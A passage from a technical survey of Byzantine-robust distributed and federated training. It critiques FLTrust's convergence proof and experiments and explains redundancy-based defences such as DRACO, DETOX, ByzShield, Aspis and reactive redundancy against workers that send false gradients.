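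The MNIST network in the experiments has well over 100,000 parameters, so the guarantee would be of little use for it even if its loss were convex, which it is not. The second premise, that all clients have the same kind of data, also fits federated learning poorly. Molodtsov and colleagues object that the theory assumes this although the method is meant for clients whose data differ, and *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020) notes the same assumption. *FL-OA* (2026), a later defence that hands the checking to an outside auditor, still makes the assumption, and its bound has a noise term of the same form as the original's.

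There is a more basic problem. The theorem defines ρ by

1 − ρ = √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24αΔ₂ + 2αL

where Δ₂ is a second noise term that also grows with √(d/|D₀|). The starting error fades only if the right-hand side is below 1. The proof sets α to μ/(2L²), which makes the last term equal to μ/L. If μ/L is 0.1, the first term is 0.999 and the total is at least 1.099, even with a perfect root dataset. The total exceeds 1 for every possible value of μ/L, and choosing a different α doesn't help. The condition for convergence, |1 − ρ| < 1, can therefore never hold, and the theorem does not show that FLTrust converges.

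The term 2αL arises because the proof allows the aggregate to be as far as 2‖g₀‖ from g₀. Cao and Lai keep the corresponding term small by accepting only updates close to g₀, while FLTrust accepts any update at less than a right angle to it. A better proof could reduce this difference but not eliminate it for an arbitrary number of attackers. If every client is Byzantine and every update is almost perpendicular to g₀, all the trust scores are tiny, but dividing by their sum restores the aggregate to full length. The model then moves almost perpendicular to g₀ and can drift away from the optimum even when g₀ is exactly right.

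Honest clients prevent this by outweighing the sideways updates. Suppose 40 of 100 updates point exactly along g₀. Whatever the other 60 clients send, the aggregate moves the model at least 77% as far in that direction as g₀ would. This is a best case, because real honest updates are noisier and less well aligned, but it shows why the rule can tolerate a Byzantine majority but not a complete takeover.

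Molodtsov and colleagues prove convergence bounds for their loss-based weights with as few as one honest worker, including for non-convex losses. Their analysis allows clients' gradients to differ by a limited amount. In the main theorem, part of that difference remains as an error that further training does not remove.

### Escaping the √d

The dependence on the number of parameters appears in experiments as well as in the proofs. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, derive errors of order √(d/|D₀|) for Cao and Lai's method, ByGARS, Zeno and Zeno++, which is little better than using the server's data alone. They also tested distance filtering and a Zeno-style score on linear regression with 50 server examples and 500 workers, 350 of them Byzantine. Both methods did well with 25 parameters, but neither converged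 properly with 100 or more.

In their own method, the server looks for directions in which the workers' gradients have suspiciously high variance and discards the updates that stand out most along them. It then uses the gradient computed from its own data only in the few directions that remain suspect, and the workers' average in all the others. This removes the factor √d from the error, and the method still worked in the regression test with 200 parameters.

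However, the bound holds only if the number of workers grows in proportion to d. A model with 100,000 parameters would need on the order of 100,000 workers, which a data centre doesn't have, though a large federated project might. The method did beat the alternatives on MNIST with 500 workers and a network of about 25,000 parameters, a case the theory does not cover. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) published a later version with the same title and central claim.

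Zhao and Wan also assume that attackers do not know the server's examples. If attackers knew them and controlled half the workers, they could send gradients that mirror the honest ones around g₀. The two groups would then be equally plausible and equally far from g₀, so the server could do no better than to use g₀ alone.

### Results on six datasets

Theory gives FLTrust little support, so the case for it depends on its experiments. Cao and colleagues used two versions of MNIST, one with the digits spread evenly among clients and one with them spread unevenly. They also used Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CH-MNIST (images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients) and HAR (phone sensor data labelled by activity, such as walking or sitting). HAR is the most realistic, since each of its 30 clients is a real phone user. CH-MNIST had 40 clients and the remaining datasets had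 100 each.

A fifth of the clients were malicious, and the root dataset had 100 examples drawn at random from the same pool as the clients' data. Every client took one local step in each round. Krum and the trimmed mean were given the exact number of attackers, but FLTrust was not.

The four untargeted attacks were label flipping, one designed to defeat Krum, one for the median and trimmed mean, and one for FLTrust. The results below show each rule's error under the attack that raised it most, with plain averaging under no attack for comparison.

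| Dataset | Average, no attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even | 4% | 90% | 13% | 13% | 4% |
| MNIST, uneven | 4% | 91% | 23% | 90% | 6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 90% | 34% | 27% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 90% | 72% | 82% | 20% |
| HAR | 3% | 22% | 36% | 13% | 5% |
| CH-MNIST | 10% | 95% | 55% | 47% | 13% |

Under attack, FLTrust was never more than four percentage points worse than plain averaging with no attack, while each of the other rules failed badly on at least one dataset. FLTrust also added little error when nobody attacked. In that case, its error on CIFAR-10 was 18%, compared with 16% for averaging, 24% for the trimmed mean and 54% for Krum, which discards all but one update.

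In the backdoor test, malicious clients trained on images with a hidden trigger and then greatly enlarged their updates so that the backdoor would survive averaging. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on the final model every time under plain averaging and 96% of the time under both the median and the trimmed mean. Under FLTrust, it worked at most 3% of the time on all six datasets.

That is good evidence that FLTrust resists backdoors that depend on oversized updates, since rescaling shrinks them. It leaves open how well FLTrust would resist attackers who keep their updates at an ordinary length and plant the backdoor gradually, because its root examples, like Zeno's, contain no trigger.

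### The adaptive attack

A defence can look strong simply because nobody has designed an attack for it. Cao and colleagues therefore adapted an existing framework for searching for the false updates that do the most harm under a given aggregation rule. Their attacker knew everything, including g₀ and all the honest updates, and tried to push the model as far as possible from where it would have gone without the attack.

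They then raised the share of malicious clients. FLTrust's error stayed close to that of averaging with no attack when up to 60% of clients were malicious on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and more than 60% on evenly divided MNIST. The limit was 40% on HAR and somewhat higher on CH-MNIST. For unevenly divided MNIST, the paper gives the limit as "over 40%" in one passage and 90% in another. With 40% of clients malicious on that dataset, the median and trimmed mean had error rates above 85%, even under the attack designed to defeat Krum.

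The strength of this evidence depends on the search, which may have missed far more damaging updates. In each round, it tried only 100 random changes to improve each malicious client's false update, which is very few for a vector with more than 100,000 entries. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

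## How does repeating the same computation expose a false gradient?

Honest workers' gradients normally differ because each worker uses a different batch, and all the rules so far have had to allow for that variation. A server that hands out the data can remove the variation by giving several workers the same model and the same batch. The honest workers then all compute the same gradient, so any different gradient must be false.

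The server only has to check whether the answers match, not whether each one looks like a good gradient. Honest machines may round differently, so *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) suggests grouping nearly equal answers together.

In 1956 John von Neumann used repetition and majority votes to get reliable results from unreliable circuits. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to distributed training and combined it with methods from coding theory, the study of how to recover a message when parts of it are missing or wrong.

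### Assignment, encoding and decoding

DRACO splits each round's batch into n pieces, one for each worker in the system. If gₖ is the gradient on piece k, the server wants the exact sum g₁ + … + gₙ. A DRACO scheme has three parts:

- The assignment determines which workers compute which pieces. On average, r workers compute each piece, so each worker computes r pieces. In ordinary distributed SGD, r is 1.
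- The encoding is the formula by which a worker combines its r gradients into one vector, so that it sends no more than it would in ordinary training.
- The decoding is the server's method for recovering the sum from the n vectors, of which up to f may be false.

Chen and colleagues give two such schemes. The simpler one, the fractional repetition code, adapts a design that Tandon, Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Coding*, made for coping with slow machines. With six workers, f = 1 and r = 3, it works like this:

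1. The server splits the batch into six pieces and the workers into two groups of three.
2. Workers 1, 2 and 3 each compute g₁, g₂ and g₃ and send the sum of the three. Workers 4, 5 and 6 do the same with g₄, g₅ and g₆.
3. In each group, the server keeps the answer that at least two workers sent.
4. It adds the two winning answers together.

Suppose the model has one parameter and the six gradients are 2, 3, 3, 4, 1 and 5. The first group should send 8 and the second 10. If worker 2 sends −100, the first group's answers are 8, −100 and 8. The vote gives 8, so the total is still correct at 18. The result would be the same if worker 2 sent 7.9 or a million.

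The server can find each majority in a single pass. It keeps one candidate answer and a counter, adds one for each match and subtracts one for each mismatch, and replaces the candidate when the counter reaches zero. If more than half the answers agree, the last candidate is the majority answer. The server's work grows in proportion to the number of workers.

If there are two liars, the outcome depends on whether they are in the same group. Of the 15 possible pairs of workers, 9 have one member in each group, and the server still gets 18. The other 6 pairs form a majority of one group. If workers 1 and 2 both send −100, they win the vote and the total becomes −90. They can make the total anything they like by both sending a different number.

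### Why f liars require 2f + 1 copies

Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind can guarantee the exact sum against f Byzantine workers unless r is at least 2f + 1. To see why, suppose only 2f workers compute piece k, and split them into two groups of f. The first group behaves as if gₖ were a, and the second as if it were b. Otherwise, they all follow the instructions.

Either gₖ is a and the second half is Byzantine, or gₖ is b and the first half is Byzantine. Each case involves only f Byzantine workers. The remaining workers never compute piece k, so their messages don't depend on which case is true. The server therefore receives the same n vectors in both cases, but the correct sums differ by a − b, so whatever sum it calculates must be wrong in at least one of them.

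The argument holds for every encoding and decoding, because it depends only on who computes piece k. If fewer than 2f workers compute it, the liars can succeed even more easily. So every piece needs at least 2f + 1 copies, and the average number of copies can't be lower. With exactly 2f + 1, at least f + 1 copies come from honest workers and form a majority, so the repetition code uses the fewest copies possible.

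Fewer than 2f + 1 copies can still be useful. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran, 2025) points out that with f copies or fewer, dishonest workers may hold all of them and agree on a false answer, which the server cannot detect. With between f + 1 and 2f copies, at least one comes from an honest worker, so a false answer always causes a disagreement, but the server can't always tell which side is right. It could find out by computing the disputed gradient itself, and *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) shows that f + 1 copies are then enough. The 2f + 1 bound therefore applies to servers that compute no gradients.

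Workers that fail to answer are also easier to handle than workers that lie. Tandon and colleagues prove that f + 1 copies are necessary and sufficient when up to f workers are silent, and recent codes such as *Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding* (2026) have the same minimum. In Tandon and colleagues' smallest example, three workers compute two gradients each and send g₁/2 + g₂, g₂ − g₃ and g₁/2 + g₃, respectively. The server can work out g₁ + g₂ + g₃ from any two of these messages.

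This scheme fails if a worker sends a false message. If the gradients are 2, 3 and 3, the correct messages are 4, 0 and 4, and the server can compute the total, 8, from any two of them. But if the second worker sends 3 instead of 0, the three pairs give 5, 8 and 11. The server can detect that something is wrong but has no reason to prefer any of the three totals. When a worker sends nothing, the server can see which message is missing, but it has to find a false message before it can discard it.

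### The cyclic code

The repetition code works only if n is a multiple of 2f + 1, so that the workers divide into equal groups. DRACO's other scheme, the cyclic code, doesn't have this restriction. It arranges the n pieces in a circle and gives each worker 2f + 1 consecutive pieces, starting one place after the previous worker's first piece. Unless there are only 2f + 1 workers, no two have the same set of pieces, so the server can't take a vote. Instead, each worker sends a weighted sum, with weights chosen so that the messages have to be consistent with each other.

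Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four workers and one false gradient. This version uses simple weights and four gradients of 2, 3, 3 and 4, so the correct total is 12.

| Worker | Message | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | g₂ + 2g₃ + 3g₄ | 21 |
| B | g₁ − g₃ − 2g₄ | −9 |
| C | 2g₁ + g₂ − g₄ | 3 |
| D | 3g₁ + 2g₂ + g₃ | 15 |

The server can compute the total from any two messages. For example, A + B, D − C and (A + C)/2 all equal 12. Suppose B sends 0 instead of −9. The three pairs without B still give 12, while the pairs with B give 21, 3 and 7.5. If B sends any false value, its three totals will differ from each other, so the server can trust the total that several pairs agree on.

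Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. With 45 workers and f = 5, the server would need 35 messages to find the total, and there are about three billion ways to choose them. Looking directly for the workers that sent false messages is faster.

In the example, B − 2C + D and A + 2B − C are both zero when every worker is honest, whatever the gradients are. B's false message changes them to 9 and 18. The table below shows how they change if one worker's message is wrong by e.

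| Liar | B − 2C + D | A + 2B − C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | e |
| B | e | 2e |
| C | −2e | −e |
| D | e | 0 |

Only B can make the second sum twice the first. The server discards B's message and computes the total from two of the others.

DRACO's decoder does the same for f liars at once, with 2f check sums. It takes its weights from the discrete Fourier transform, which describes a list of n numbers as a mixture of n waves with different frequencies. The encoding ensures that the honest messages, read off one parameter at a time across the workers, contain only n − 2f of these frequencies. Anything that the server finds at the other 2f must come from a liar. The decoder then has five steps:

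1. The server reduces each worker's vector to a single number, its inner product with a random vector. With probability 1, a false vector also gives a false number.
2. It measures the 2f unused frequencies in the resulting list of n numbers. These depend only on the liars' errors.
3. Since at most f of the n errors are non-zero, each frequency of the list of errors is a weighted sum of the f frequencies before it, with the same f weights throughout. The 2f measurements provide f equations, from which the server finds the weights. It then uses them to calculate the frequencies it could not measure.
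4. It reverses the transform to get each worker's error. The workers whose errors are not zero are the liars.
5. It discards their messages and combines the remaining ones into g₁ + … + gₙ.

The random vector saves a lot of computation because the server can search for Byzantine workers using n numbers instead of n vectors with millions of entries. The weights are complex numbers, which would double the size of each message, but workers can avoid this by putting half of the gradient's entries in the real part and half in the imaginary part.

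Tandon and colleagues had already used the cyclic assignment for silent workers, and *Gradient Coding from Cyclic MDS Codes and Expander Graphs* (2017) had built similar codes from classical coding theory. DRACO added a decoder that can find the false messages.

### The same model as without attackers

The server recovers the exact sum in every round, so the model is always identical to the one that ordinary training with honest workers would have produced from the same starting point and batches. Any proof that ordinary training converges, including for non-convex losses, therefore applies to DRACO without changes. The same is true of convergence proofs for any other algorithm that needs only a sum over the data, such as accelerated gradient descent. By contrast, Zeno and FLTrust each needed a new proof, and both proofs have serious problems.

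Repeating the computation works no matter how much honest gradients from different data differ. In the six-worker example, the second group's sum could have been 10,000 instead of 10, and the server would still have recovered the correct total, because it never compares one group with the other. Spread among honest gradients limits rules that use only the updates, but it doesn't matter here because honest copies of the same calculation are identical.

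As long as at most f workers are Byzantine, nothing they send affects the model. Small, well-hidden false gradients are therefore no more effective than large ones, and the workers can't plant a backdoor through their updates. But DRACO checks only whether the gradient was computed correctly. If someone has put poisoned examples in the server's own dataset, the honest workers will all compute the same harmful gradient and the vote will accept it.

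### Experiments on Amazon EC2

Chen and colleagues ran DRACO on 45 machines in Amazon's EC2 cloud and compared it with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the received vectors. They trained two networks on MNIST, one on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters), and a small text network on Movie Review, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

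In each of 10,000 rounds, the experimenters picked one, three or five workers at random to be Byzantine. In one attack, these workers reversed their gradient and multiplied it by 100. In the other, they sent a vector with −100 in every entry.

The next table shows DRACO's speedup over the geometric median in reaching a given accuracy under the reversed-gradient attack. Each cell lists the speedup with the repetition code first, then with the cyclic code.

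| Byzantine workers | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-10, 88% | Movie Review, 95% | Movie Review, 98.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 4.2 / 3.3 | 5.4 / 4.2 | 12 / 9 |
| 3 | 2.8 / 2.2 | 4.3 / 3.4 | 6.4 / 4.5 | 19 / 13 |
| 5 | 4.1 / 3.3 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 7.5 / 4.7 | 19 / 12 |

On CIFAR-10, DRACO also reached 90% accuracy, which the geometric median never did, even with a single Byzantine worker. Under the constant attack, the median sometimes failed to converge, while DRACO converged in every experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. The median loses what the attacked workers would have contributed, and its convergence proofs often require a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

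Both attacks are crude, which would be a serious weakness in an experiment on FLTrust or Zeno but matters less here because the theorem covers every possible attack by up to f workers. The experiments needed to establish DRACO's running time, and the comparison with the geometric median favoured DRACO because the median has no simple formula and takes a long time to compute for large models. According to a poster by Chen and colleagues, DRACO took about five times as long as the median to compute gradients on large networks, but the median took about twenty times as long as DRACO to combine them.

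DRACO did less well in an outside test. In *AGGREGATHOR*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) trained a network with 1.75 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using 19 workers and no attackers. DRACO reached the same final accuracy as their system, which ran rules such as MultiKrum and the coordinate-wise median, but it always processed at most a tenth as many batches per second. MultiKrum took only 19% longer than plain averaging to reach half of the final accuracy.

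Damaskinos and colleagues blame the slowdown mainly on the repeated gradients. These can't fully explain it, because DRACO was about as fast with f = 4 as with f = 1, although f = 4 requires three times as many gradients. Encoding and decoding probably account for some of the slowdown, since Chen and colleagues found that these could take several times as long as ordinary gradient computation. The software also differed, as DRACO ran in PyTorch and the other rules in TensorFlow.

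### Exact recovery or approximate progress

DRACO and Zeno both rely on data that the server holds, but they offer quite different guarantees.

| | Zeno | DRACO |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine workers allowed | Any f below n | f up to (r − 1)/2 |
| Result of each round | Progress on average, minus an error term | The exact sum |
| Conditions on the loss and gradients | Smooth loss, bounded variance and length | None |
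| What the server's data must provide | An unbiased sample of the loss | The batches that the workers use |
| Main extra work | The server tests every update | Each worker computes r times as many gradients |

In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, Zeno made progress with 12 of 20 workers faulty. DRACO could not do the same, because r can't exceed the number of workers, which limits it to 9 faulty workers out of 20. Even the milder case with 8 faulty workers would require r = 17, so every worker would have to compute 17 of the 20 pieces, and dividing the work would gain almost nothing. A data centre that expects one or two faulty machines among many needs an r of only 3 or 5, and the faults then don't affect the model at all.

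Underestimating f can also do more damage to the repetition code than to Zeno. In the seven-worker example, one uncounted attacker only slowed Zeno down. In the repetition code, one uncounted attacker can give the attackers a majority in a group, and they can then set the model's next step to whatever they want. A server can limit this damage by applying a robust rule such as the median to the groups' majority answers instead of adding them up. *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) does this with fewer copies than DRACO needs, but loses exact recovery.

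## How cheaply can redundancy be had?

DRACO needs 2f + 1 copies of every gradient to guarantee the exact sum, so tolerating 15 Byzantine workers takes 31 copies. A cluster of 150 workers then produces about as many different gradients per round as five workers would without redundancy.

The 2f + 1 bound applies when the server must recover the exact sum in every round, hands out all the copies in advance and computes no gradients itself. Methods that need less redundancy drop one of these conditions. DETOX and its successors accept a few false gradients, reactive redundancy adds copies only after a disagreement, and a third approach has the server compute a few gradients itself to resolve disagreements.

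### Small random groups

DETOX works like DRACO's repetition code, but with much smaller groups and an extra step at the end:

1. Before training starts, the server divides the workers at random into groups of r, where r is odd.
2. In each round, it splits the batch into one piece per group, and every worker in a group computes the gradient on that group's piece.
3. The server takes the majority answer of each group as the group's vote.
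4. It sorts the votes into buckets, averages each bucket, and applies a robust rule such as the median to the averages.

Byzantine workers control the vote of a group of three if they make up at least two of its members. When one worker in ten is Byzantine, the probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. With 150 workers there are 50 groups, so about 1.4 votes are false on average. For groups of five, the probability is about 0.009, which gives an average of 0.26 false votes out of 30. (With exactly 15 Byzantine workers, the averages are slightly lower, at 1.33 and 0.22.) Three copies reduce the share of false vectors from 10% to about 3%, and five copies reduce it to about 1%.

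The last step still needs a robust rule because, with 15 Byzantine workers and groups of three, about four in five random groupings contain at least one group with a Byzantine majority. The groups stay the same throughout training, so if the same workers remain Byzantine, any such majority lasts for the whole run.

Grouping also makes false votes easier for the robust rule to tell from honest ones. The total batch stays the same size, so a group of three processes three times as many examples as a single worker would without grouping, which cuts the variance of an honest vote to a third.

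Rajput and colleagues prove that at most one vote is false on average if r is at least 3 + 2 log₂ f and no more than one worker in 80 is Byzantine. With 15 Byzantine workers, that means 11 copies instead of 31, but only in a cluster of at least 1,200 workers. The limit of one in 80 comes from a loose proof, and they say they did not try to optimise the constants. When 10% of workers are Byzantine, their general bound grows with r, while the true probability that Byzantine workers win a vote falls by about two-thirds for every two extra copies.

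They also show that the final gradient is nearly as accurate as sampling noise allows, almost regardless of how many workers are Byzantine. But for a guarantee that holds with 98% probability, the theorem requires about 590 buckets, each containing at least one vote. With 11 copies, that takes some 6,500 workers.

The experiments used a much smaller cluster, with 45 workers on Amazon EC2 in groups of three. Five of the workers were Byzantine. Rajput and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG13 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. They ran each robust rule with and without DETOX. One of the rules, Bulyan, first selects plausible updates and then takes a kind of trimmed mean. In the strongest attack, "a little is enough", the colluders estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients and send a vector that stays within their spread. The table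 gives the accuracy under this attack.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with DETOX | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with DETOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |
| Median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |

On CIFAR-10, DETOX raised accuracy by 34 to 43 percentage points, with an average of nearly 40. Some of this gain may be luck, since five Byzantine workers placed at random among 45 have about a 60% chance of controlling no group. The comparison also favours DETOX because its workers computed three times as many gradients. The plain rules might have done better with batches three times as large.

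The extra work did not slow training overall. The server combined 15 votes instead of 45 gradients, and a round took as little as a third of the time. Under a weaker attack that reversed gradients, the median reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 five times as fast with DETOX as without it.

### When attackers choose their places

Random groups protect the server only if the attacker can't choose which workers to corrupt. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy consider an attacker who knows the groups and can corrupt any f workers, choosing different ones each round if necessary. With 15 corrupt workers, this attacker can control 7 of the 50 groups of three by corrupting two workers in each, which makes 14% of the votes false. Without redundancy, only 10% of the gradients would be false.

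Larger groups make this worse. With groups of five, the same 15 liars can control 5 of the 30 groups, or 17%. It takes only (r + 1)/2 liars to control the vote of a group of r workers, so as groups grow, the share of false votes can approach twice the share of liars.

The weakness of groups is that two workers who share one piece share all their work. ByzShield, the system that Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy propose, spreads the copies so that any two workers have little in common. With 15 workers and three copies, it works like this:

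1. The server cuts the batch into 25 pieces and arranges them in a 5 × 5 grid.
2. It marks the cells with five symbols so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. Such an arrangement is a Latin square.
3. It assigns one worker to each symbol, and that worker computes the five pieces that carry the symbol.
4. It does the same with two more Latin squares and ten more workers. It chooses the squares so that any symbol from one coincides with any symbol from another in exactly one cell.

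Two workers from the same square then share no pieces, and two from different squares share exactly one. A pair of Byzantine workers can therefore corrupt one piece in 25, whereas if the workers were split into groups of three, the pair could corrupt one group in five. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy tried every possible placement of the Byzantine workers to find the largest share of gradients they could falsify.

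| Byzantine workers out of 15 | No redundancy | Groups of three | ByzShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% |

With six or more liars, ByzShield also does worse than no redundancy.

Spreading the copies helps because it limits how many pieces the liars hold more than once. Three liars who compute five pieces each hold 15 copies between them, and they need at least two copies of a piece to capture it. In ByzShield's assignment, any three workers together hold at least 11 different pieces, so at most four of the 15 copies are duplicates. The liars can therefore capture at most four pieces, and the search found that the true maximum is three. Mathematicians call an assignment an expander if every small set of workers covers many different pieces. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy prove that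 their designs have the best expansion possible.

*Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) takes this further with Aspis, a system in which the server creates a separate piece for every possible set of r workers. Every pair of workers therefore shares some pieces, and the server can look for pairs that disagree.

The honest workers always agree with each other, so they form a set of at least n − f workers without disagreements. If the liars contradict everyone, only one set of that size exists, and the server ignores all the workers outside it. Finding the largest such set is hard in general, but took at most 15 milliseconds for 100 workers.

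Byzantine workers can avoid detection by all contradicting the same f honest workers. Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 out of seven are Byzantine and contradict only 4, 5 and 6. Worker 7 then agrees with everybody, so the server finds two sets of four workers that agree with one another, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, and cannot determine which is honest. It falls back on majority votes followed by a median.

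But choosing victims also limits the Byzantine workers, who can falsify a piece only if all r workers assigned to it are either Byzantine or chosen victims. There are 2f such workers, and by symmetry the Byzantine ones have a majority in half of the possible sets of r drawn from them. The number of false pieces is therefore at most half the number of ways to choose r workers from 2f. With 15 workers, three of them Byzantine, and three copies of each piece, this is 10 pieces out of 455, or 2.2%.

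The worst-case comparison assumes 15 Byzantine workers among 150 and three copies of each piece of data, although ByzShield's design would need 147 workers.

| Assignment | Largest share of false gradients | Gradients each worker sends per round |
|---|---|---|
| No redundancy | 10% | 1 |
| Groups of three | 14% | 1 |
| ByzShield | 3% | 49 |
| Aspis | 0.4% | 11,026 |

All three redundant assignments use the same number of copies, but ByzShield and Aspis split each batch into many more pieces, and workers have to send a separate gradient for each piece. At this scale Aspis would have 551,300 pieces, so every batch would need at least that many examples.

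Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and five copies of each gradient computation, and placed the liars where they would do the most damage. Under the "a little is enough" attack with three or five liars, ByzShield was at least 20 percentage points more accurate on average than DETOX or the median alone. When nine liars reversed their gradients, they won 60% of DETOX's votes, and its accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of random guessing. ByzShield still reached fairly high accuracy, but MultiKrum without redundancy did better.

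Training took 10.8 hours with ByzShield, 4 hours with DETOX and 3.1 hours with the median alone. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy attribute ByzShield's longer training time partly to communication, since each ByzShield worker sent five gradients per round instead of one.

Aspis did even better against the "a little is enough" attack, beating DETOX and the median by at least 35 points on average with 15 workers, two or four of them Byzantine. It had no such advantage against reversed gradients, although fewer false gradients got through. Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute this to the number of pieces each batch is split into. Even 15 workers need batches of at least 455 examples, and large batches can slow training and make the model less accurate.

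They therefore designed a variant, Aspis+, for weaker attackers who can't choose their places and who stay the same for some time. With seven workers, it needs only seven pieces, arranged so that every two workers share exactly one. The server shuffles the workers' places each round. Two Byzantine workers must disagree with an honest worker to outvote it on a piece, and the shuffling keeps grouping them with new honest workers. An honest worker never disagrees with more than f others, so any worker that does must be Byzantine. In the experiments, Aspis+ found all the Byzantine workers within five rounds.

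### Adding copies only after a disagreement

A server can keep the guarantee of an exact sum and still save copies if it doesn't hand them all out at once. It takes 2f + 1 copies to correct a false gradient, but only f + 1 to detect one. Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, use this difference:

1. The server gives each example to f + 1 workers. If they all return the same gradient, it must be correct.
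2. If they disagree, the server gives that example to f more workers. The majority of the 2f + 1 answers is correct, and anyone who sent a different answer is Byzantine.
3. The server excludes those workers from the rest of the training and lowers f accordingly.

Against 15 Byzantine workers, the server starts with 16 copies and needs 31 only for disputed examples. Each dispute exposes at least one of these workers, so disputes can occur in at most 15 rounds of the whole training run. Once the server has excluded ten Byzantine workers, six copies are enough. As long as all 15 behave honestly, the server still needs 16 copies.

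Sixteen copies of each gradient is still a lot of computation for a cluster that may have no Byzantine workers. Gupta and Vaidya therefore propose a second version that runs ordinary training, with one copy of each gradient, and checks only some rounds. The server checks each round with probability q, and it decides only after the workers have sent their gradients, so they can't predict which rounds it will check.

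Gupta and Vaidya define efficiency as the number of gradients used divided by the number computed, and show that its expected value in a round is at least 1 − 2fq/(2f + 1). With 15 liars (f = 15) and a check in one round out of 20 (q = 0.05), this bound is 95%. The figure is misleading because it weights every round equally, although the few rounds with checks account for much of the computation. A check requires at least 16 copies of each gradient instead of one, so the workers compute an average of at least 1.75 gradients for each one the server uses. To limit the extra computation to 5%, the server could check at most one round in 300.

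Byzantine workers can do a lot of damage between checks. A worker that sends a false gradient every round sends an average of 19 before the first check if the server checks one round in 20, and 299 if it checks one in 300. In these rounds the server uses the plain average of the gradients, which even one Byzantine worker can control.

Gupta and Vaidya argue that this does no lasting harm, because SGD converges from any starting point and so can recover once the Byzantine workers have been removed. That holds for a convex loss, but a neural network may end up with a different and worse model. A worker that sends correct gradients until the last round and then sends a false one also has a 95% chance of not being checked, and no later rounds remain to repair the damage. The server could always check the last few rounds, or use a robust rule in the unchecked rounds. Gupta and Vaidya suggest combining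 their scheme with such rules but report no experiments.

They also propose adjusting q during training so that the server checks more often when the loss is high. This saves work late in training, but checks also become rarer just when attackers would gain the most from having waited.

### Disputes that the server settles itself

Hofmeister and colleagues show how a server can settle disputes with very few computations of its own, even when workers send only the sum of thousands of gradients.

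*Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (Hofmeister, Maßny et al., 2023) explains the idea as a game between two players, one of whom lies. Suppose two workers compute gradients for the same four examples, and the correct gradients are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The honest worker reports their sum as 10, and the liar reports it as 2.

1. The server asks both for the sum of the first two gradients. Both answer 3, so they must disagree about the other two, whose sum is 7 according to the honest worker and −1 according to the liar.
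2. The server asks for the third gradient. Both answer 3, so the fourth must be either 4 or −4.
3. The server computes the fourth gradient, gets 4, and knows who lied.

The liar can answer truthfully at any point, but this only moves the disagreement into the other half. Each question halves the number of examples in dispute, so 14 questions are enough for 10,000 examples. The server picks one parameter on which the two sums differ and asks only about that. Each time, one worker sends a single number instead of a whole gradient, and the other replies with one bit to say whether it agrees.

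With f + 1 copies, the server may have to settle f disputes this way, since each may expose only one liar. Extra copies reduce its work. If each group has f + u workers, at least u of them are honest, so the server can reject any answer that fewer than u workers support. At least u liars must then support the same wrong answer to force the server to compute a gradient, and that computation exposes all of them. The server therefore computes at most f/u gradients, rounded down. The table shows this tradeoff for 15 liars.

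| Copies of each gradient | Gradients the server computes, at most | Disputes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 15 |
| 17 | 7 | 14 |
| 18 | 5 | 13 |
| 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 23 | 1 | 8 |
| 31 | 0 | 0 |

The number of disputes falls more slowly than the number of computations, because liars can start a dispute and then fail to support each other. The server can settle such a dispute by counting votes.

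Hofmeister and colleagues prove that no scheme with the same kind of groups can use fewer server computations. The liars can split into teams of u and have each team give a false value for a different example. In each case, u workers contradict the rest of the group, and those u could be the only honest ones, so the server has to compute every disputed gradient.

The paper also calculates the savings for ten lying workers, 10,000 examples and a model with a million parameters. Its scheme needs 11 workers where DRACO needs 21, which cuts the total data sent by 48%. The server computes at most ten gradients, while each worker computes 10,000. The answers to the server's queries total about 300 bytes, compared with two megabytes for one full gradient. In theory, 14 bytes might be enough, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.

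Time could be a bigger problem than data. A dispute over 10,000 examples can take 29 exchanges of messages, and the server may have to settle disputes one at a time. With 15 liars and 16 copies, that could mean 435 exchanges before the server can update the model once. If the server then excludes the liars it has caught, they can't delay training this way again. Workers also need the gradients of individual examples to answer the server's questions, so they must either store those gradients or recompute them.

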